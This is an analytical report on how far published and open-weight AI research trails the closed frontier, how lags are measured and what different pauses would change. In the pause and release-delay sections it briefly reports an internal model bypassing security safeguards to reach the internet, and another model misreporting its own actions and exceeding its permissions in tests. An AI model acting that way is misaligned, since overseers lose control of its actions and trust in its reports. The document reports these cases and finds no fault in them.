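# How far published AI research lags the closed frontier, and what a pause does to that gap

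## What is published, what is closed, and what a pause would stop

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these models. They publish part of what they know about the work and keep the rest private. Everyone else (universities, smaller companies, governments without their own laboratories) works from public papers, code, datasets, and models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The size of the gap between public and private knowledge is a technical question, but it has also become a political one because companies and governments now argue about pausing the training of stronger models. A pause could shrink the gap, widen it or leave it unchanged, depending on what stops.

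### Making a frontier model

Developers first collect an enormous body of text, and often images and audio, then filter it and remove duplicates. In pre-training, they have a neural network predict this material piece by piece and adjust its internal numbers (the weights, or parameters) to improve its predictions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but needs more work before it makes a good assistant.

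That work is post-training, in which developers fine-tune the base model on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Using such checks to train a model on its own attempts at problems is called reinforcement learning for reasoning. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as needing a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of labour, so a limit on chips restricts pre-training most.

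An outsider who wants to match OpenAI's models has to get both pre-training and post-training right, and the share of progress from each has shifted over time. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released internal figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on how well the company's base models predict unseen text, measured by log-perplexity (lower is better). thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same, and concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Then pre-training picked up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early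 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The exact shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain, because the test text was a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase.

### What outsiders can learn from a release

A paper or technical report describes as much of the work as its authors choose. Training code goes further, because another team can run the procedure without guessing at details the prose left out, though they still need the data. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as the complete weights and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model. Anyone who downloads all this can use the model, examine it and train it further, but they may learn almost nothing about how the developer made it. For example, according to *Selecting Language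 Models for Social Science* (2026), the documentation for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge".

In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 releases, or groups of related releases, against 24 criteria for disclosing pre-training. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 criteria on average, while the 14 entries that came with substantial data and code met 16.07. Part of that difference comes from the grouping itself, because the availability of data and code affected both an entry's score and which group it belonged to. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 stated the size of the training data, five adequately explained how the developer acquired it, and none supplied training code or data that an outsider could replicate. Developers do not always disclose more over time.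 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, scored 6 on three entries and then 5, 4 and 3. The audit did not cover post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) is a fuller release, which published weights and training code and identified every dataset used. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the reverse of the gpt-oss case, released recipes and results for 48 training runs without the resulting weights, so anyone who wants those models has to pay to train them again. A team that has weights but no recipe can use the model straight away but does not know how to make a better one.

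### Four layers on one date

The lowest layer is the published record: every paper, technical report, dataset, training log, piece of code and set of open weights that anyone could obtain on 30 November 2026.

The next category is the released frontier, the most capable closed model that outside customers can use. They can query it and build products on it, but they can't see its weights or how it was trained.

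The next level above that is unreleased models. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. She does not name the sources, and outsiders cannot check how large the gap is. OpenAI's own chart provides independent evidence that some gap exists. It includes an internal model, and thezvi reads a further drop in log-perplexity from GPT-6.2 to that model. Some unreleased models are already used internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "internally deployed" only for models that carry out privileged tasks such as AI research, and warns that outsiders may find the best unreleased models especially hard to assess.

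Unpublished methods are a separate layer, because a company can release a model without publishing the method behind it, or the reverse. This layer includes training recipes, data mixtures, ways of designing rewards, and the many experiments that failed. Some of it is in code and some only in people's heads. Pachocki acknowledged that his figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but nobody can train a model from a log-perplexity score. The closed frontier consists of the best models inside any developer, released or not, and the best methods there.

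### The published floor

The published floor is the capability that a competent team could rebuild from the published record alone, given a stated amount of computing power. It is convenient to write it as F(t, C), where t is the date of the record and C is the computing power. "Competent" here means people who can run a large training project but have never worked inside a closed developer. "Alone" rules out stolen files, hired insiders and the outputs of closed models. Open weights do count, since they are part of the record, and so the floor cannot lie below the best open-weight model as long as the team has enough chips to run it. (If a pause forced everyone to delete their downloaded weights, the floor would drop to whatever the recipes alone can produce.)

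The definition needs C because teams with the same knowledge can build different models if they have different amounts of computing power. Suppose two teams read the same papers and follow the same recipe, one with 100,000 chips and the other with 1,000 of the same type. The larger team trains for 100 days and uses 10 million chip-days. The smaller team would need 10,000 days, or a little over 27 years, to do the same computation. If it also stops after 100 days, it has done one percent of the computation and has a weaker model. The claim that "the public could rebuild this model" is therefore neither true nor false unless we specify how many chips the public would use and for how long.

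The recipe may also help less on a small cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) collects evidence that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, and that several of the most important improvements in training methods bring a different benefit at large scale than at small. So the small team cannot predict its result by subtracting a fixed amount from the large team's. It also has trouble finding out which of the hundreds of published ideas would still work in a larger run, because testing them requires a larger run.

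### Three lags that are easy to confuse

People often say that public AI is a certain number of months behind the closed frontier without saying what they measured. The example of an invented company, Northgate, shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | Northgate first uses a new reinforcement learning technique |
| 1 June 2025 | A model trained with it solves 70% of a hard mathematics test inside the company |
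| 1 October 2025 | Customers get access to the model |
| 1 February 2026 | Another developer's open-weight model solves 70% of the same test |
| 1 September 2026 | A paper describes the technique well enough for others to reproduce it |

The release delay is the time between a model existing inside a company and outsiders being able to use it, which was four months, from June to October. The capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it, which was eight months, from June to February. The method lag is the time between a closed developer first using a technique and a public description good enough to reproduce it, which was eighteen months.

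An evaluator outside Northgate, who could not test the model before October, would put the capability lag at four months and miss half of it. (For real figures, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about four months in general capability in May 2026 and six to seven months in cyber capabilities that October.)

The open-weight model caught up seven months before the paper appeared. Its developer might have found the technique independently, made up for the lack of it with more computing power, or trained on the outputs of Northgate's released model (distillation). A short capability lag is therefore weak evidence that the methods are public. Conversely, a technique may be public for years while nobody outside the leading companies has the chips to benefit fully from it.

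### What a pause would stop

"Pause" covers at least three different arrangements, and they do different things to F(t, C).

In a company halt, one or more leading developers choose to stop. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Neither decision binds other developers, who keep training and publishing, so published research keeps advancing, and so does the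 closed frontier if even one leading company carries on. The halting company may also keep advancing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay. Such a halt can let rivals catch up with the company's models while its stock of unpublished methods keeps growing.

A training cap is a legal or agreed limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a worldwide version called the "Compute Pause Button". Research continues under a cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that a cap would not pause AI development even if governments set it below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would still bring improvement. In the notation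 above, C stays fixed for everyone who complies, while t keeps advancing. How quickly the floor then rises depends on how much of the new research is published.

A research halt adds restrictions on the research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty of this kind, and *The Closing Window* (2026) examines a regime modelled on it. The draft bans large training runs and limits research that contributes to frontier AI, but allows narrow systems that its drafters consider safe. Scher's list of compliance checks includes reviewing certain research before publication. If these restrictions worked, publication of the restricted research would stop as well. Everyone would keep the papers and weights that were already public, and little would be added except leaks and work by people who broke the rules.

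No general pause of any of these kinds has happened, so claims about how each would affect the gap rest on argument and modelling.

### Why the floor matters

The floor matters partly because of what happens after a pause. The draft treaty has no end date, and its drafters intend it to last until the conditions around AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous. Suppose that takes twenty years. Engineers retire or change fields, companies close, and knowledge that nobody wrote down is lost. If governments then allow frontier training again, new teams start from the published record and whatever chips they have, and the floor is what they can reach at first. But if companies archive their code and weights, which a treaty could require, the new teams might recover more than the floor.

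The other reason is cheating. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a covert state project, an established AI company, and rogue academics or others with few resources. An established company would start from its own unpublished methods, well above the floor. A state project that had not recruited from the leading companies or stolen files would start at the floor. The rogue academics would also start there, but with far fewer chips and therefore a much lower value of F.

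Finke describes a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. Finke thinks this would put the state on roughly equal footing with the leading signatories. That follows only if the floor at that amount of computing power is close to what the signatories can do. If the floor is far below that, the state would have the chips but would still have to rediscover or steal the methods.

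Some rediscovery might not need many chips. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

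## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Published estimates of the capability lag in 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Part of the spread exists because open-weight models are closer to the frontier at some skills than at others. Much of the rest comes from the different rules people use to decide when one model has caught up with another. The estimates generally leave out the release delay.

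### Counting the months

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to compare models. An open-weight model's lag is the time from when a closed model first scored at least as high on a benchmark to when the open-weight model was released. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this rule to the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It counts only the 23 of its 324 open-weight models that beat every earlier open-weight model.

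On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from the research group Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro has 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 153 days later, on 20 April 2026, so it was about five months behind.

Kimi K2.6 scored 1.9 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, but their uncertainty ranges (148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi, 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini) overlap almost entirely, so it seems reasonable to call the two models level. The lag can also be counted from GPT-5, a closed model that Kimi K2.6 clearly outscored. GPT-5 has 150.0 points and came out on 7 August 2025, which gives a lag of 256 days, or more than eight months. Because the frontier moves in jumps, counting from GPT-5 instead of Gemini 3 Pro adds over three months to the lag.

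Epoch AI settles such cases with a statistical rule. It resamples its benchmark scores at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the index each time. If the open-weight model beats the older record holder in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available, found the last date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that model, and counted the days since. The gap averaged four months over that period.

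Averaging the lag over every day tends to give a longer figure than measuring it only on release days, because the lag grows until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it appeared. If no better open-weight model had followed for six weeks, the lag would have grown to six and a half months. yaroslavvb measures each model on its release day, which may be one reason for the low figures of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

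### Four months or six

Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight model averaged 8 points below the best model overall during the same five months of 2026 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). That is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The 8-point gap and the measured lag of four months look inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, a rise of 8 points takes almost seven months, and even at 15 points a year it takes more than six.

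Most of the discrepancy comes from the 5% rule. The distance in points is a plain subtraction with no allowance for noise, while the lag in months can count an open-weight model as level with a closed one that is probably somewhat better. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. At 14 points a year, those two months equal a little over 2 points of tolerance, about the difference between Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The remaining discrepancy is small enough to come from rounding and uneven release timing.

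So four months is better read as the shortest lag that the test results do not rule out, and six months is closer to a best guess. Under the 5% rule, limited testing can also shorten the measured lag, because a model with few benchmark results has a more uncertain score and can more easily win 5% of the redraws.

In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months (3.5 before rounding) and a distance of 7 points. The move from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened. The confidence interval on the earlier lag ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI has since switched from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days. The earlier average also covers very different periods. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in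 September 2024.

### Thresholds, and which way to look

A combined score hides which skills an open-weight model has matched. The threshold method treats each benchmark separately. For each of a series of score levels, usually five percentage points apart, it measures the time from the first closed model's crossing to the first open-weight model's. If one pair of models accounts for several crossings on the same benchmark, those crossings count once.

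If the benchmark's operators never tested the model that would have crossed first, the method makes the wait look too long when that model is open-weight and too short when it is closed. Someone therefore has to review the crossings and discard the implausible ones. In a May 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements first and people overruled some of them, leaving about 110 crossings. First crossings also favour lucky results, and closed models have more chances to get one because most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones.

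The lag between a closed model and the open-weight model that matches it can be dated by either release, and the choice changes the trend. A backward-looking lag is dated by the open-weight release and measures how long ago a closed model first reached the same performance. A forward-looking lag is dated by the closed release and measures how long it takes before anyone can download something as good. Policymakers usually want the forward-looking lag, but only the backward-looking one can be measured for current models.

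Recent forward-looking figures are too short because they count only the records that open-weight models have already matched, and the bias is worst for the latest closed models. Suppose closed models set two records in January, and an open-weight model matches the first in April while the second still stands in June. Counting only the matched record gives an average lag of three months for January, but the real average must be higher because the second record has already stood for five months.

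Dating each lag by the open-weight release avoids the problem but produces some odd data points. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, is assigned a lag of about ten months on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 because it was the first open-weight model to pass a level that closed models had reached that much earlier. The model itself was less far behind closed models than this lag suggests.

The backward-looking lag can also be short while the gap in capability is large. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But as yaroslavvb points out, the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show when an open-weight model would reach 60.

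### Public tests and private ones

In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed ones in May 2026 by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks, whose problems anyone can look up, and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

The obvious explanation is training to the test. A developer may fail to remove benchmark problems from its training data, or it may keep adjusting its model until the benchmark score goes up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a developer can easily do the latter by building many reinforcement learning exercises that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do it more aggressively, and lists this among the reasons its own four-month estimate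 may be too low.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on a public and a private software benchmark for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). SWE-bench Verified, the public one, is a set of real problems from open-source projects. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on it, about 6 points below GPT-5.5's 81.0%. In PortBench, the private one, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, about 36 points below GPT-5.5's 78.0%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on its own uncontaminated test, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

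But PortBench may be harder, so the contrast cannot isolate the effect of keeping problems secret. An easy test can hide a gap even without cheating. On one set of contest mathematics problems in the same assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, which is so close to the maximum that there is little room for a gap to show.

Private tests have their own bias, which makes the lag look longer. Many testers don't want to send secret problems to the developer's servers, so they run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise to keep no data. These hosts sometimes introduce bugs that make the model slightly worse, which is hard to notice. Leaving out a prompt can also lower scores. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without one that Z.ai supplies. Closed developers have also had some exposure to tests that count as private. For instance,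 OpenAI had access to the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which could have helped its models reach a given score earlier and so lengthened the measured lag.

Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own cloud servers with the recommended settings, and reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check the set-up. It measured the 36-point difference on PortBench using that same set-up.

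For everyday work the lag may be even longer. Even private benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train on, and the big closed developers get far more feedback from paying customers. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3, Moonshot's next large model, may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmark mix, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, which helps users but has little to do with how well anyone can train a model.

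### Two lags behind o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first large reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, R1 crossed thresholds that o1-preview had crossed first, so the lag by the threshold method is 130 days, or 4.3 months.

Cloutier and colleagues estimate a lag of 8.5 months for the same generation. They used a handful of benchmarks typical of the period, including contest mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and ran most of the tests themselves. They rescaled each benchmark so that the best result of the period equals 100, then took a plain average. R1 initially trailed the leading closed model by 12.1 points on this scale. DeepSeek's updated version, R1-0528, closed that gap at the end of May 2025.

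The disagreement is about what counts as catching up. R1 matched o1-preview at some things after four months, but DeepSeek needed another four months to match o1-preview's average score on the chosen tests. Other tasks took longer, such as those in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that a model has to solve by writing code. Around August 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that neither version of R1 had caught up with o1 on WeirdML. Newer Chinese models had roughly matched DeepSeek but not passed it, so the gap was still open after 11 months.

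The lag was 4.3 months if measured to when a second developer had a working reasoning model, and 8.5 months, perhaps longer, if measured to when a model could replace o1-preview across a range of work.

### Whether the gap is growing

The same 8.5 months underlie a larger dispute about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into an early scaling era, a reasoning era and an agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools. They find that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found instead that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests.

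The two sides disagree mostly because they start from different estimates of the lag behind o1-preview. If R1 caught up only with its May 2025 update, the lag was 8.5 months, and the later figures of 4.8 to 6 months are a clear improvement. If R1 had already caught up in January, the lag was 4.3 months and has since grown slightly.

The claim of halving is also fragile because it rests on only three eras, and the last step holds only if Opus 4.5 is the starting point. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues picked, and the catch-up time fell by only about 30% when measured against it. Their method also follows only the first leading models of each era. Closed developers now release new models more often (every 51 days on average in the agentic era, against 120 in the reasoning era), so several better closed models may be available by the time an open-weight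 model matches the one that opened an era.

The lag seems to be shrinking on the Artificial Analysis index. yaroslavvb's figures fall from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in spring 2026. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the lag on this index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. But when he did the same for 18 individual benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost perfectly flat, at just under five months throughout.

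On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) published a new count in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. A lag of three months is still at the short end of the range.

Others expect the lag to grow. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, up from the three to six months that Mozilla had estimated for open-weight models in September. It cites tighter rules on renting advanced chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation. The article also gives current scores from the Artificial Analysis index, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. This 18-point deficit is consistent with a 93-day lag if closed models passed Kimi's level only three months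 earlier and then pulled away quickly. In that case, the backward-looking lag will lengthen over the following months unless a much better open-weight model arrives.

Together, the broad measures from 2026 fit a lag of about four to six months, with no clear trend. Private tests suggest a longer lag.

### Cyber skills

Government institutes have studied the lag most closely in hacking, because defenders want to know how long they have before anyone can download a model that matches today's best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

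The two ends of AISI's range come from different kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The second was a group of simulated networks, or cyber ranges, in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack on its own. One range requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new.

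Open-weight models may be weaker at long tasks than at short ones, which would fit the rest of the evidence, but AISI regards the ranges as the weaker evidence because it has few of them. A model that stalls halfway through a range may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of its plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly.

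GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, is useful for comparing methods because so many people tested it.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| Combined cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
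| Agentic benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Combined general benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
| Cyber ranges (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

For a single model, the longest lag in the table is twice the shortest. A change of two or three months between reported estimates may therefore come only from a different choice of tests.

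In October 2026 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, led the open-weight field on Epoch AI's cyber index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months. That is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but the two institutions used different tests, so it is hard to say whether the gap widened over the summer. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models lagged by about seven months at judging from photographs how far someone has got with assembling IKEA furniture.

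These cyber figures also describe past gaps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns that the four-to-seven-month lag it measured cannot be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match them. The gap was large in July. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% and GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the British and American institutes, but according to The Decoder it still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

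The release date of an open-weight model is also becoming less clear. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights while it finished safety work. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the analyst firm RedMonk has found that such waits are getting longer overall and that the reasons are shifting from safety to business. A lag measured only up to the announcement leaves out this wait, during which nobody outside the company can download the weights.

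### Why open weights are a poor gauge of public methods

The developers of the best open-weight models also keep secrets, as Ul Islam and Zaman's audit showed. Moonshot and Z.ai have unpublished data mixtures and failed experiments, and they may have trained on the outputs of closed models. A team that had only the papers might build something worse than Kimi K2.6, so the best open-weight model may not show what published research alone can produce.

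The lag also depends on which companies choose to release weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offers their successor, Muse Spark, only as a service. Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scores 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, more than Kimi K2.6 and almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. If Meta had released the weights that day, the open-weight lag would have dropped to about two months, even if Meta had published nothing about its methods.

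Differences in computing power have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored 1.8 points lower. With OpenAI's chips, Moonshot's methods might have produced a better model than GPT-5, which would have shortened the lag without any change in what the public knew. A team with those chips and only published research would have had more computation than Moonshot but not its private know-how, so its model could have been better or worse than Kimi K2.5.

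## Models that exist before anyone outside can use them

Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to six months on broad measures, but that gap doesn't include the time between the end of a closed model's training and its release. Outsiders can only estimate this delay, because they seldom learn when a model finished training.

### How long some models have waited

GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, so training ended in early August 2022.

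Their figure for Claude Mythos is much less certain. They assume that Anthropic finished training it in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the June release of Claude Fable 5, which they treat as the public release of Mythos. If training ended in mid-January, the delay was 145 days, and if it ended in mid-March, 86 days. The end of the delay is also debatable, because AISI was already testing Mythos Preview in April, so a few outsiders had access about two months before everyone else.

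For most other models, outsiders can only estimate the minimum delay before release, using the earliest sign that the model existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showed GPT-6 Astra to selected business customers in early August 2026, according to a *Time* report that 董 summarises in *OpenAI押注Astra*. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, so the delay was at least about four weeks.

In 2025 OpenAI had a model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 28 August, Delaney and Acharya (2025) predicted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI would not release it for months. OpenAI may never have released the model itself, and may instead have built what it learned into later products.

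OpenAI had the model behind its more recent mathematics for at least eight weeks without releasing it. It first revealed the model on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, with a solution to a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, so the model must have existed by about 4 September. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model and wrote, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was working to release the model responsibly. Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) still described it as unreleased on 31 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but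 it isn't clear whether that is the mathematics model, a descendant of it or something unrelated.

GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some internal tests, the model had misreported its own actions or exceeded its permissions. OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefly paused training in the meantime. If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable as the model it replaced, customers waited at least seven weeks for that level of capability.

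These few cases may not be typical. Outsiders know about the mathematics model because OpenAI wanted to publish its proofs. If a company says nothing about an internal model, outsiders have no starting date from which to measure the delay before release.

### Adding the delay to the lag

If a closed model exists for R months before release and an open-weight model matches it L months after release, the full capability lag is R + L. The low case below adds the Mythos delay to the shortest broad estimate of L, and the high case adds the GPT-4 delay to the longer estimate.

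| Case | Release delay (R) | Lag after release (L) | Full lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 114 days, or 3.7 months | 4 months | 7.7 months |
| High | 218 days, or 7.2 months | 6 months | 13.2 months |

With the ten-month lag that open-weight models show on some private benchmarks, the high case would rise to 17 months.

The high case is probably too high for 2026, because it combines a delay from 2022 and 2023 with a lag from this year. Cloutier and colleagues put the average time between leading releases at 213 days in GPT-4's era and 51 days now. If every model still waited 218 days, about four finished models would be awaiting release at any moment (218 / 51 ≈ 4.3). That is possible, but OpenAI and Anthropic would then be selling models several generations behind their best.

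The low case may also be too high for some skills, because R and L in the table come from different models. On the benchmark mix that Cloutier and colleagues use, Kimi K3 may already have passed Fable 5 by the time their article came out on 21 August, 73 days after Fable 5's release. If it had, adding the assumed 114 days gives a full lag of at most 187 days, or about six months, for that model on those tests.

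### When the sum misleads

The sum estimates how long the public waits for an open-weight model that matches a closed one. Open developers trail by less than that, because they also hold models back before release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Suppose a developer holds a closed model for four months before releasing it, and five months after that release, another developer releases an open-weight model that matches it and that it had kept in-house for two months. The public has waited nine months for the open-weight model, but its developer was only seven months behind.

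Release delays could also distort the trend. Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that open-weight models only seem to catch up faster because OpenAI and Anthropic spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot and Z.ai do. They reply that long delays aren't new, since GPT-4 waited even longer for release than Mythos. If delays really have fallen from 218 days to 114, they can't explain why the measured lag shrank, because with a shorter delay the measurement starts earlier and the lag comes out longer. But this comparison covers only two models, and one of the dates is an assumption.

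Another problem is that a model may be far from finished when its training "ends", which can mean that pre-training is over but months of post-training are still to come. If that was true of GPT-4, the model OpenAI had in August 2022 was much less useful than the one it released in March 2023. GPT-6.1 Astra was much closer to release, and OpenAI still judged it unfit for customers. Measuring the delay from an early checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through its development) counts all the remaining work as waiting time.

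A model may also lead in only one field. Outsiders know OpenAI's mathematics model mostly through the mathematical results OpenAI chooses to show them. According to Resident, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Mint reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a firm mathematical footing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. These results don't show whether the model is also ahead at programming or office work, so its release delay shouldn't be added to a lag in general capability.

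### Reasons to keep a model inside, and reasons to sell it

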